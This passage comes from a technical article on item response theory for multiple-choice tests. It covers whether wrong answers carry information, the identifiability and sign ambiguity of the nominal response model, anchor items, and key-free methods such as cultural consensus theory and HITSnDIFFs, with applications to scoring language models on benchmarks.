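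Real test-takers' true abilities are unknown, but researchers can examine how consistent their scores are. In *Extracting Information From Wrong Answers in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Sympson (1993) fitted his own model to the answers that 2,607 applicants for military service gave to 86 vocabulary items. The model replaces the straight line a_k θ + c_k with a more flexible curve and needs 25 parameters for a five-option item. He then simulated an adaptive test using the applicants' real answers. Compared with the three-parameter model, his model raised the reliability of the scores as much as lengthening the test by 25 percent would have.

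Some of that improvement may not come from the wrong options. Sympson also reports that the three-parameter model could not fit the observed proportion of correct answers on some items. His flexible model fitted those proportions better, which would have improved the scores even if every wrong answer had counted the same. His result also isn't evidence for Bock's NRM in particular, which he considered suitable only where test-takers can be relied on to skip questions they can't answer.

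### How much do the scores change?

Tomkowicz and Rogers asked whether students would receive different scores under different scoring methods. They used the June 1999 school-leaving examinations in social studies and chemistry from Alberta, Canada, sampling 4,000 students per subject. They compared the number of right answers with ability estimates from four models, after converting all the scores to a scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

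On items without obvious clues for a shrewd guesser, NRM estimates typically differed from number-right scores by 1.9 to 2.4 points, depending on the subject and the students' level. The two-parameter model ignores which wrong option a student chose, yet its estimates differed from number-right scores by 1.5 to 2.0 points. So most of the difference seems to come from giving more weight to the more discriminating items.

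The changes were larger on 14 chemistry items that each had an absurd option that most students could rule out. Among the weaker students, about 17 percent had NRM estimates at least one standard error from their number-right score, compared with 14 percent under the two-parameter model. These students might pass under one scoring method and fail under another. In the doctoral thesis behind the study, *Comparison of Ability Estimates from Dichotomously and Nominally Scored Testwise Susceptible*, Tomkowicz (2000) concludes that wrong answers have only a weak influence on ability estimates.

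The wrong options can add worthwhile precision even when they change the scores only slightly. For the 30 copies of the worked item, the NRM reduces the standard error at θ = 0 from 0.37 to 0.31. When one estimate uses all the information in the data and another uses only part of it, the variance of their difference is approximately the difference between their error variances. The NRM and right-or-wrong estimates therefore typically differ by 0.2 units of ability, or 2 points on the Alberta scale. Over a population with a standard deviation of 1, they would correlate at about 0.98 if precision were similar throughout. The wrong options add as much precision here as 13 more items would, but an evaluator who saw that correlation might conclude that they were useless.

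The Alberta comparison also can't show which scores were better. It had no outside measure of what the students knew, and Tomkowicz and Rogers formed their ability groups from the number of right answers.

### García-Pérez's objection

Most claims for the NRM rest on information curves computed from the fitted parameters. García-Pérez (2014), in *Multiple-Choice Tests*, argues that these curves can be wrong. He fitted three models to the same real test: the NRM, the three-parameter model and the multiple-choice model, which extends the NRM to allow for guessing. The two models that use the wrong options appeared to give more information than the three-parameter model, as earlier studies had found. But he judged the advantage to be an artefact and ran two simulation studies to test this.

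The simulations confirmed his suspicion. He concludes that the NRM has a structural defect when applied to multiple-choice items. The multiple-choice model did better than the three-parameter model only when the popularity of distractors both rose and fell as ability increased, a pattern he says is rare in real tests.

Guessing can make a model report information that isn't there. Suppose the probability of a correct answer to an item is 0.25 + 0.75 / [1 + exp(−1.5θ)], so that even the weakest respondents succeed a quarter of the time. The three wrong options are equally popular at every ability, so they carry no information beyond being wrong. If we fit an NRM to a very large number of answers, with abilities known and following a standard normal curve, it correctly gives the three wrong options equal slopes. But under the NRM, the probability of a correct answer must fall towards zero as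 ability falls, instead of towards 0.25. The best fit is therefore a compromise, with a slope for the correct option about 1.03 higher than that of the wrong options.

| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information in the answer | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Information computed from the fitted NRM | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

At θ = −1, the information calculated from the fitted model is more than twice the true amount. The model treats a correct answer from a weak respondent as strong evidence of ability, when the respondent may just have been lucky. Anyone comparing this NRM with a well-fitted three-parameter model would see a large gain in information for weak respondents and mistakenly attribute it to the wrong options. For above-average respondents, the three-parameter model would appear more informative. DeAyala and Koch's adaptive tests showed a similar pattern, though it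 could have other causes.

An evaluator can avoid this error by using the same correct-answer curve for both scorings, as Drasgow and colleagues did. The decomposition given earlier also does this, since both of its terms come from one NRM. But it still relies on estimated slopes, and errors in these tend to increase the apparent gain. Suppose an item's three wrong options are equally popular and have equal true slopes, so the true V is zero. If each slope estimate has an independent standard error of 0.3, the variance among the three estimates will average 0.06. For an item otherwise like the worked one, that would appear as a gain of about 18 percent at θ = 0. Ockwell's slopes had standard errors of about 0.16 with 515 students. With about 100 respondents the errors would be roughly twice as large, and many AI evaluations have no more respondents than that.

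García-Pérez's conclusion about real tests is more open to dispute. Sympson examined 270 questions from the SAT, the US university admission test, and found that on about one in six, the proportion of correct answers fell between very low and moderate ability, then rose. He attributed this to plausible distractors that attracted moderately able students more than weak ones, a kind García-Pérez considers rare. The decomposition also allows some gain when every distractor steadily loses popularity as ability rises, provided the rates differ. García-Pérez's result is therefore best taken to mean that such gains are possible but usually too small to matter.

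A percentage gain computed from fitted parameters, such as the 101 percent published for language models, describes the fitted model. To test whether the respondents' errors contain that extra information, an evaluator could estimate abilities from half of the items twice, once using which wrong options the respondents chose and once using only whether they were right or wrong. The evaluator would then compare how well the two sets of estimates predict right and wrong answers on the other half, which needs gold labels for that half.

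The table compares the two ways of using right-or-wrong scores with the NRM.

| | Binary accuracy | Binary item response theory | Nominal response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it uses | The number of right answers | Which items the respondent got right | Which option the respondent chose on each item |
| Treatment of wrong options | All count as zero | All count as zero | Each has its own slope and intercept |
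| Main assumptions | Every item deserves equal weight | One ability, local independence and a suitable curve for the correct answer | One ability, local independence, straight-line log-odds between options and enough respondents per option |
| What it reports | A percentage correct | Ability with a standard error, and the difficulty of each item (often also its discrimination) | Ability with a standard error, and the standing of every option |
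| Main risk | It ignores differences between items and between errors | It discards any information in the choice of wrong option | It can mistake guessing or noisy slopes for information |

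## What must be assumed before the answers determine ability?

The calculations so far used slopes and intercepts from an earlier fit. A fit can determine them only if the model is identifiable, meaning that only one set of parameter values could have produced the observed answer probabilities. If two sets give the same probabilities, we can't tell which is right, however much data we have. As Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, we then need a further restriction before we can interpret the parameters.

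The NRM is not identifiable as it stands, because several changes to its parameters leave every probability unchanged. Most of these changes only require choosing a convention, but one reverses the ability scale.

### Constants, origin and unit

Adding the same number d to all of an item's slopes multiplies every exponential in the formula by exp(dθ), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. A number added to all the intercepts also cancels. Only the differences between options' slopes and intercepts affect the response probabilities, so analysts need a rule for choosing one set of values.

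Fei and colleagues make each item's slopes sum to zero, and its intercepts too. The item with options A to D already follows this rule, since 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.8 = 0 and 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.0 − 0.8 = 0. In *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025) prefer to set the correct option's slope and intercept to zero when there is an answer key. The slopes of A to D would then be 0, −0.8, −1.4 and −1.8, so each distractor's slope shows how far it is from the right answer. Both rules give the same probabilities.

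The zero of the ability scale is also arbitrary, which was one reason for leaving the intercepts out when ranking the options. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every θ and halving every slope leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Analysts usually fix the zero and the unit by giving ability a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average of the group tested, so the same language model would get a lower number in a stronger group.

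The mean and standard deviation of ability are conventions, but its bell shape is an assumption about the respondents. Haberman (2006) showed in *Joint and Conditional Estimation for Implicit Models for Tests* that when the NRM's option scores are fixed in advance, more than one distribution of ability is compatible with the same answer probabilities. A test has only finitely many possible total scores, so even answers from unlimited respondents would reveal only a finite number of facts about the distribution.

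### The upside-down scale

The remaining ambiguity comes from the product aθ. If we replace θ by −θ and every slope a by −a, the two minus signs cancel and all the probabilities stay the same. The table shows this sign change for the worked item.

| Option | Original slope | Reversed slope | Intercept (both) | Probability at original θ = 1, reversed θ = −1 | Probability at original θ = −1, reversed θ = 1 |
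|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

On the reversed scale, D has the highest slope and looks like the correct option, while A looks like the worst mistake. Respondents who chose A on many such items would rank at the bottom. The standard normal distribution doesn't rule out this reversal because it is symmetric around zero. The version a fitting program returns can depend on its starting values, and Segado and colleagues leave the signs undetermined until the fit is finished.

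The ambiguity also arises without Bock's formula. Chen, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *HITSNDIFFS*, consider an ideal case with no random errors, in which a better respondent never chooses a worse option. If we list the respondents in order of ability, all those who chose a given option are next to each other. This is also true if we reverse the list, so the choices determine the order of the respondents but not which end has the highest ability.

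The partial credit model avoids the problem because its levels are ordered in advance. Someone has decided that level 2 is better than level 1, and that decision sets the scale's direction.

### Why only one sign is missing

With a single ability dimension, there are only two possible combinations of item directions, because all the items share the same θ. If each item's direction could vary independently, a test of 100 items would have 2^100 combinations, and a few gold labels would be of little use.

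Suppose a test has two copies of the worked item, and half the respondents have θ = 1 and half have θ = −1. Under local independence, 14 percent of respondents choose A on both. If we reversed only the slopes of the second copy, 5 percent would. The answers therefore show whether the two items' slopes have the same direction along θ. The same is true across the whole test, so the only thing the answers don't determine is which end of the common scale represents high ability.

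An answer key settles which end of the scale means high ability. After fitting the NRM, the analyst checks whether the keyed options tend to have the highest slopes and reverses all the signs if they don't. The ordinary NRM doesn't otherwise use the key, because its formula doesn't include which option is correct. Fei and colleagues also use the key during the fit, because their extended model includes a guessing process that becomes stronger as an item gets harder for a respondent. That difficulty depends on which option is correct, so reversing the scale would change the predicted answers.

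### From the highest slope to the correct answer

Once we know the sign, the NRM's candidate for the correct option on each item is the option h with the highest slope. The odds of choosing h over any other option keep growing with ability, so the probability of choosing h approaches one. In the worked item, the probability of choosing A rises from 0.52 at θ = 1 to 0.97 at θ = 5.

The option that becomes most likely as ability increases without limit may not be the most likely choice for anyone who took the test. On the reversed scale of the worked item, D becomes the most likely choice only above θ = 2, where just 2.3 percent of respondents fall if ability follows a standard normal distribution. Naming D as the answer would rely on extending straight lines into a region with almost no data.

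Even if the strongest respondents clearly favour option h, treating h as true is a further assumption. Benchmarks with answer keys give some idea of how often this assumption fails. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 language models to flag suspicious gold labels in seven benchmarks. Of the flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. So when the response pattern conflicts with the key, the key is usually at fault, but in about one in five flagged items it was not.

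*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar check on three statistics exams, covering every multiple-choice question that no more than one language model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions on one exam and none on the other two. The other questions checked were hard, depended on a picture, or referred to another question that the models had not seen, so the models' near-universal failure on them was not evidence of a wrong key.

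The conflict also occurs in tests of people. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* removed three items that had negative discriminations, meaning that people with less of the measured ability were more likely to give the keyed answer. Without a key, an NRM would have scored some other option as correct on each of them.

θ reflects whatever the items have in common, so treating it as ability is a separate assumption. Language models also differ in how strongly they prefer certain answer positions and in how sharply they concentrate probability on one option. Fei and colleagues warn that a plain NRM would absorb these differences into θ. If preference for the first position were the largest difference among a group of models, θ might mostly measure that preference. We could then use anchor items to find which end of the scale goes with more correct answers, but the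 scale would still be a poor measure of knowledge.

### Anchor items

Without an answer key, only the sign of the ability scale is undetermined, so a few items with gold labels, called anchors, may be enough to set it. The evaluator fits the NRM to all the answers, then compares the gold option's slope with the slopes of the wrong options on each anchor. The anchor supports the current direction if the gold option's slope is higher than the others, and supports reversing it if the slope is lower.

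An anchor can mislead because its gold label is wrong, because its slopes are poorly estimated, or because strong respondents share a mistake. Suppose each anchor independently points the right way with probability 0.9. A majority of five errs when at least three point the wrong way, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. One anchor alone would err 10 percent of the time, three would err 2.8 percent of the time, and nine would err about 0.09 percent of the time. The quality of the anchors matters as much as their number. If each points the right way with probability 0.7, a majority of five errs 16 percent of the time.

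The calculation also depends on the anchors failing independently. Land and Bikel traced wrong labels to mechanical labelling rules and to errors copied from older datasets, and either can affect many items at once. In the worst case, all five anchors are right or wrong together, and using five is no safer than using one. It would be better to take anchors from different sources and check each by hand, even if the benchmark has a reputation for being clean. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports finding more invalid questions in two benchmarks that another team had already revised systematically.

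Anchors must also be items that some respondents get right and others get wrong. If every language model gets an item right, the answers contain no information about whether the gold option's slope is higher than those of the wrong options, which no model chose. An anchor fixes the direction of only the dimension it measures, so five algebra anchors are little help with a law test.

### Other ways to fix the sign

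An evaluator with no gold labels may know that one respondent is stronger than another. Political scientists use similar outside knowledge when they apply item response theory to votes in a legislature. The votes determine members' positions only up to a reversal of left and right, and *ℓ₀-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) notes that party membership can show which end is left.

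The two respondents should be far apart in ability. If their true abilities differ by 0.5 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.3, the estimates will be in the wrong order about 12 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if the abilities differ by 1.5. But a respondent with a general reputation for strength may not be strong on the test being used. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested nine small language models on a mixed benchmark, and one of the weakest overall was the best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

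Without gold labels or a known ranking, the evaluator can assume that respondents beat chance. Each direction of the scale implies its own answer key, made up of the highest-slope options. In the group split evenly between θ = 1 and θ = −1, respondents choose A 31 percent of the time and D 13 percent. Random choice among four options would give 25 percent, so the assumption favours A. The assumption doesn't have to hold for every item, because the whole test shares one sign, but it has to hold on balance.

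Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, work out how much this assumption contributes when crowd workers answer yes-or-no questions. They write a worker's chance of being right as (1 + r)/2, where r is the worker's reliability. It is 1 for a worker who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, so their reliabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If they err independently, the rate at which two of them agree, minus the rate at which they disagree, is the product of their reliabilities. The three products are 0.48 for workers 1 and 2, 0.32 for workers 1 and 3, and 0.24 for workers 2 and 3. We can then recover

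r₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

so r₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. Workers who were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree exactly as often. Bonald and Combes prove that the answers identify every reliability if at least three workers are informative and the average reliability is positive. With only two informative workers, we would know the product of their reliabilities but neither one separately.

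The sign is hard to find in practice when the crowd is barely better than chance. Bonald and Combes give the example of two workers who are often right, two who are equally often wrong, and many others who do little better than guessing. The members of each pair agree with each other and disagree with the other pair. Only their weak agreement with the rest of the crowd shows which pair to trust. Bonald and Combes also derive a lower bound on the number of questions needed. Part of this bound is proportional to the inverse square of the summed reliability, so halving that sum makes this part four times as large.

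The assumption can also be true by definition. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) notes that one definition of the true answer implies that workers are more likely to be right on average. For instance, if "true" meant "what most people would say", the crowd could hardly be wrong overall. Such a definition may be reasonable for labelling pictures, but an evaluator of expert-level questions wants to know whether an answer is correct, not whether a crowd agrees with it.

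Rozza and colleagues prove that under a stricter model, the answers alone determine the sign. In their model, each respondent gives the true answer with a fixed probability and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong options, and respondents err independently. If there are at least three options and at least three respondents whose accuracy differs from chance, the answers determine everyone's accuracy, even when all respondents are below chance.

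For example, two groups of three respondents might answer items with three options, with each member of the better group right half the time and each member of the worse group right one time in six. In either group, any two members agree on 37.5 percent of items. But all three members agree on 15.6 percent of items in the better group and 14.9 percent in the worse one. With two options, this difference would disappear, because respondents who are right with probability p and respondents who are wrong with probability p agree with each other equally often.

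The two patterns of agreement differ so little that it takes about 2,000 items to separate them by two standard errors. The difference also depends on errors being spread evenly over the wrong options. If a single distractor attracts most of the errors, poor respondents who agree on it look like good respondents who agree on the correct answer. The NRM is designed to describe wrong options that differ in appeal, and allowing for these differences makes the reversed solution possible again.

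### One dimension, independence and overlap

All these remedies assume one dimension is enough. With two or more, each dimension has its own unknown sign, and the axes can also rotate. Suppose respondents differ separately in law and algebra. We could describe each respondent by a law score and an algebra score, or by an overall score and a score for the difference between the two subjects, and both descriptions would predict the same answers. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that this choice remains even after fixing the mean and variance of every dimension. Segado and colleagues found 14 dimensions in about 10,000 students' answers to a physics test, and they had to choose a rotation before interpreting them.

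Local independence matters because the NRM attributes every association between a respondent's answers to θ, whatever its real cause. The crowd models instead assume that different respondents' answers to the same item are independent once the true answer is fixed. Related AI models may easily violate this assumption.

*Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* (2023) proves that, as the number of items grows without limit, the answers can identify curves of no particular formula, so exact straight lines between options are not essential in principle. The proof still assumes one dimension, local independence and curves that always rise with ability. The last condition gives the scale a direction. Lin and Xu (2023), in *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models*, make a similar assumption for models that classify people by their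 skills. In one of these models, having the required skills must raise the chance of completing a step. Without that condition, the labels for the groups with and without a skill could be swapped.

The sets of items answered by different respondents also have to overlap. Suppose one group of language models answers items 1 to 50, another group answers items 51 to 100, and no model answers items from both sets. Each group's ability scale then has its own origin, unit and sign, and anchors in one set of items don't help fix the scale for the other. Imposing a standard normal distribution on all the models' abilities still produces a single list, but only by assuming that the two groups of models are equally able on average.

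*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) describes a comparable limit for language models that grade answers in several languages. Its method needs no human labels to correct for how a particular judge scores a particular language. But it can estimate the correction only for pairs of judge and language that have already been tested, so a new judge or language requires new scores.

### Guessing parameters

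The three-parameter logistic model has a further ambiguity, which involves its minimum chance of success, the guessing parameter g. When every item has a slope of 1, the model's formula is

P(right | θ) = [exp(θ) + g exp(b)] / [exp(θ) + exp(b)]

Here b is the item's difficulty. If we add a small number to exp(θ) for every respondent and subtract it from both exp(b) and g exp(b) for every item, neither the numerator nor the denominator changes. The table uses 0.4 for this number.

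| | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing parameter, item 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Guessing parameter, item 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Difficulty, item 1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Difficulty, item 2 | 1.39 | 1.28 |
| Ability, weaker respondent | 0 | 0.34 |
| Ability, stronger respondent | 1.39 | 1.48 |
| Weaker respondent's chances on items 1 and 2 | 0.47 and 0.40 | 0.47 and 0.40 |
| Stronger respondent's chances on items 1 and 2 | 0.73 and 0.63 | 0.73 and 0.63 |

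A respondent with no ability has a 20 percent chance of getting item 1 right in one version and no chance in the other. The versions also give different gaps in ability between the two respondents, 1.39 and 1.15. No set of right and wrong answers could show which version is correct.

According to Noventa and colleagues, the psychometricians Maris and Bechger first showed this for items with equal slopes. A later group argued that the three-parameter model is unidentifiable in general, but Wu corrected them. If abilities are fixed unknown quantities, the model is identifiable, apart from the usual choice of origin and unit, when at least four respondents have different abilities and at least two items have different slopes. Van der Linden and Barrett, in *Linking Item Response Model Parameters*, show that the model is also unidentifiable when all respondents have the same ability, because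 their answers then give only one point on each item's response curve, which isn't enough to determine its shape.

Noventa and colleagues add that assuming a distribution of ability can distinguish the two versions. The change shown in the table stretches some parts of the ability scale more than others, so if abilities follow a normal curve in one version, they don't in the other. Requiring a normal curve therefore selects one version, but the estimate of how much people guess then depends on that assumption.

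### Identifiable but still uncertain

A model can be identifiable and still have parameters that real data barely determine. *Identifiability of the Multinomial Processing Tree-IRT model for the Philadelphia Naming Test* (Womack, Taylor Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes identifiability, a property of the model that concerns what unlimited data would reveal, from estimability, which depends on whether the data at hand lead to a unique estimate. A prior distribution can produce a unique estimate even when the model is unidentifiable, because it favours one of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Getting a single estimate from a program therefore does not show that the responses determine it.

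Guessing parameters are often hard to estimate even where they are identifiable, because different combinations of guessing, slope and difficulty can produce nearly the same curve over the range of respondents' abilities. Only very weak respondents' answers show the bottom of the curve, and few respondents are weak enough to show it for an easy item. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) recommends against estimating the parameter from data when more than about 90 percent of respondents answer correctly. Adding respondents would help by providing more wrong answers at low ability, but adding items would not, since each item has its own lower limit. In the visual ability test, the researchers had estimation problems when they gave each item its own guessing parameter, so they made the items share one.

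An estimate may also be infinite. When Haberman treats each ability as a separate unknown, no finite estimate exists for a respondent with the highest or lowest possible score, or for an option that nobody chose. In his data from a trial of the TOEFL English test, one perfect score among 2,720 test-takers was enough to make the ordinary method fail. A prior keeps such estimates finite, but their distance from the other estimates then depends largely on the prior.

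*CurveShift* (2026) tested whether newer AI agents did better on hard tasks than their general ability would predict. The researchers added a coefficient for this to a two-parameter model and estimated it together with the slope of the hard tasks. A steeper slope already predicts that the newer, abler agents will do better on those tasks, so a change in one parameter could offset a change in the other. Even the sign of the estimated coefficient depended on how the researchers wrote the model and where they started the fit. They attribute this to the solutions being nearly equivalent, not to a failure of the fitting program.

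Refitting a model from several starting points and under several priors can reveal this kind of weakness. It doesn't work in the same way for a reversed scale, because both directions fit equally well. Even if every run returns the same direction, that doesn't show which end means high ability.

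## Has ability been recovered without an answer key?

Anthropologists needed to estimate ability without an answer key long before AI evaluators did. Someone studying how a community names its crops doesn't know in advance the right answers or which interviewees are experts. The anthropologist Boster asked Aguaruna people to identify the manioc plants in a garden. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which he took as a sign of knowledge. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) turned this idea into a statistical model, cultural consensus theory, that estimates each respondent's competence and the answer key together.

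### Competence from agreement

The theory's three main assumptions are that one answer key applies to everybody, that respondents answer independently of each other given that key, and that each respondent has the same probability of knowing the answer to every item, meaning all items are equally difficult.

That probability is the respondent's competence, D. A respondent who doesn't know the answer picks evenly among the L options, so the chance of a right answer is D + (1 − D)/L. Two respondents i and j can match because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because neither knows it and their guesses coincide. Adding the probabilities of these cases gives

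P(i and j match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

We can observe how often two respondents match without knowing any answers. If M_ij is the proportion of items on which they match, rearranging the equation gives an estimate of the product of their competences:

D_i D_j ≈ (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1)

For true-false questions, this is the same product of reliabilities that Bonald and Combes used for crowd workers, and three respondents are again enough in principle to separate their competences. The theory assumes that competence is never negative, which determines the sign.

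To test the method where they could check its results, Romney and colleagues gave 40 true-false general-knowledge questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. They showed the calculation for four of the students, two strong and two weak. The strong pair agreed on 34 of the 40 questions, so M is 0.85 and the product of their competences is about 0.70. The weak pair agreed on 22, which gives a product of 0.10. No four competences fit the products for all six pairs exactly, so the method uses the values with the smallest squared errors.

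| Student | Competence from the four students' agreement | Competence from all 41 students' agreement | Competence from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak 1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Strong 1 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Strong 2 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Weak 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Across all 41 students, the estimates based on agreement correlated at 0.93 with those based on the answer key. The agreement-based estimates were slightly higher on average (0.54 against 0.49), as we would expect if the students shared some of their errors.

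The competences then determine how much each vote counts. On a true-false question, a respondent with D = 0.8 is right 90 percent of the time, so their vote multiplies the odds of their chosen answer by 9. A respondent with D = 0.2 is right 60 percent of the time, so their vote multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the two disagree, the odds favour the better respondent's answer by 9 to 1.5, or 6 to 1.

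This weighting recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers from the full group. It missed the false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* had the last name Burton, which most of the students thought was true. The calculated probabilities on this test were so close to 0 or 1 that the mistake apparently did not show in them. With only the four selected students, the method got 37 answers right, and the students had split two against two on all three questions it got wrong.

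Romney and colleagues recommend checking whether a single factor explains most of the agreement between respondents. Here the largest factor was five times the size of the next. This check can detect subgroups with different beliefs, but it didn't detect the shared mistake about *Spartacus*. Such a mistake may not matter to an anthropologist, since the correct name for a plant in a community is whatever its knowledgeable members call it. It does matter to an evaluator who wants to know which statements are true, because respondents can agree on a false one.

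The theory also doesn't use which wrong option a respondent chose, except to check whether it matches someone else's choice, because it assumes that guesses are spread evenly across all the options.

### Ranking respondents by their choices

Chen and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their method, HITSnDIFFs, ranks respondents from their choices alone and allows some wrong options to be better than others. It starts from the ideal case described earlier, in which a better respondent never chooses a worse option.

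They illustrate this case with four respondents answering three items, each with options A, B and C in order of merit. The answers in the table below follow that design. We can turn them into a grid with a row for each respondent, a column for each option of each item, and a 1 wherever a respondent chose that option. When the rows are in order of ability, the 1s in each column are next to each other, as they are for respondents 2 and 3, who both chose B on item 3. Mathematicians call this the consecutive ones property. The order 1, 3, 2, 4 would break it by separating respondents 1 and 2, who both chose A on item 1. For these answers, only the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse have the property.

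The algorithm finds this order by repeated averaging. It gives the respondents arbitrary starting scores, then sets each option's weight to the average score of the respondents who chose it. Each respondent's new score is the average weight of the options they chose. In this example, the starting scores are 6 for respondent 2 and 0 for everyone else.

| Respondent | Answers | Start | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 20 rounds |
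|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | 0 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.62 |
| 2 | A, A, B | 6 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 1.58 |
| 3 | B, B, B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| 4 | B, C, C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.35 |

The scores are in the right order after three rounds, although we never specified that A is better than B. If we continued, every score would end up at 1.5 and the ranking would be lost. The important result is the pattern of differences that takes longest to disappear, which in this example is proportional to 1.00, 0.67, −0.43 and −1.24.

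Each round of averaging multiplies the list of scores by a fixed matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the multiplication only stretches or shrinks, by a factor called its eigenvalue. A list of equal scores is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 1. The lasting pattern of differences is the eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue, about 0.89 here. HITSnDIFFs efficiently finds the order of the scores in this second eigenvector by updating only the differences between neighbouring scores and rescaling them after every round to keep them from shrinking to zero.

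Chen and colleagues prove that HITSnDIFFs recovers the right order, or its exact reverse, when the answers are perfectly consistent, only one order (with its reverse) has the consecutive ones property, and everyone answers the same number of items. Real answers are never perfectly consistent. Faster algorithms can solve the ideal case, but they return nothing when no perfect order exists, whereas HITSnDIFFs always returns a ranking. The proof does not cover rankings from inconsistent answers, so their quality has to be tested by experiment.

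### Choosing the able end

The averaging can't determine which end of the ranking is the top. If we had given the 6 points to respondent 4, the order would have been reversed. Chen and colleagues choose the direction with a rule based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of choices is. Entropy is zero when everyone chooses the same option and highest when the choices are evenly divided. For ten respondents, it is 0.47 bits if nine choose one option and the tenth chooses another, and 1.57 bits if they split four, three and three.

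The rule compares the tenth of respondents at each end of the ranking. For each group, it averages the entropy of the choices over all items, and it takes the end with the lower entropy as the high-ability end. The reasoning is that able respondents converge on the correct answer, while weak ones guess and scatter their choices.

The NRM doesn't always behave this way, because its weakest respondents also converge on an answer. On the earlier item with options A to D, the entropy of the choices is 1.52 bits at θ = 1 and 1.88 bits at θ = −1, so the rule correctly ranks the more able respondents higher. But at θ = −5, three quarters of respondents choose D, and the entropy is only 0.91 bits. In a group whose abilities ran from −5 to −1, the rule would rank the weakest respondents highest.

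In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when the items were so hard that few answers were right, the ranking of respondents was nearly reversed on data generated from the nominal response model (NRM) and the graded response model. It stayed accurate on data from a model in which weak respondents guess. They attribute the reversal to an arguably unrealistic set-up, since real test-takers would guess when items are too hard for them. That argument may not apply to related AI models, which need not guess when they fail.

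### Simulations and small real tests

In their main simulations, Chen and colleagues generated answers from the graded response model, the NRM and a model by Samejima that adds guessing to the NRM. They usually simulated 100 respondents and 100 items with three options each. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the estimated order and the true one, which is 1 for a perfect ranking.

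Two of the competing methods were given information that HITSnDIFFs lacked. One used the answer key to rank respondents by their number of right answers. The other fitted a graded response model using the order of all the options from best to worst. When the number of items varied, HITSnDIFFs ranked respondents at least as accurately as these two methods and the other key-free methods on data from all three models. It also did well when respondents skipped some items. The methods with the key were more accurate when there were very few respondents.

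HITSnDIFFs can beat a count of right answers without having the key because it uses differences between items and between wrong options, which counting ignores. The fitted graded response model was also at a disadvantage on the data with guessing, because it doesn't allow for guesses. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with an NRM whose direction had been set by the key, which would show more directly how much the lack of a key hurts the ability estimates.

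The simulated items were also unusually informative. Abilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slopes went up to 10, which is about 2.9 when ability is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy fell when the maximum slope was 2.5, or about 0.7 after rescaling. The slopes of the item with options A to D span 1.8, so a real test could easily lie between the two.

Another simulation used published item parameters from a 40-question test called American Experience, which 2,692 students had taken. This is probably closer to an ordinary exam. HITSnDIFFs again outperformed the other key-free methods, but this time the methods with access to the key did better.

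The results on real data were weaker. Chen and colleagues used six small tests on Chinese, English, information technology, medicine, Pokémon and science, with 36 to 111 respondents and 20 to 36 items. They compared each method's ranking of respondents with their number of right answers. On average, two older methods did slightly better than HITSnDIFFs. One was HITS, an algorithm for ranking web pages that here gives high scores to respondents who choose the same options as other high scorers. HITSnDIFFs was far ahead on two of the six tests, and no method was consistently best.

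These tests can't show which method measures ability best, because the number of right answers on 20 items is only a rough measure of ability. In the simulations, HITSnDIFFs was sometimes more accurate than that count. The entropy rule also has little data to use in groups of this size, since a tenth of 36 people is three or four.

### A physics test without its key

Smith and colleagues fitted the NRM to much larger samples from the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation, the physics test discussed earlier, without specifying which options were correct. They used two independent data sets, each combining answers from before and after instruction. One had 12,388 sets of answers, mostly from the PhysPort database, and the other had 9,875 from the LASSO assessment platform.

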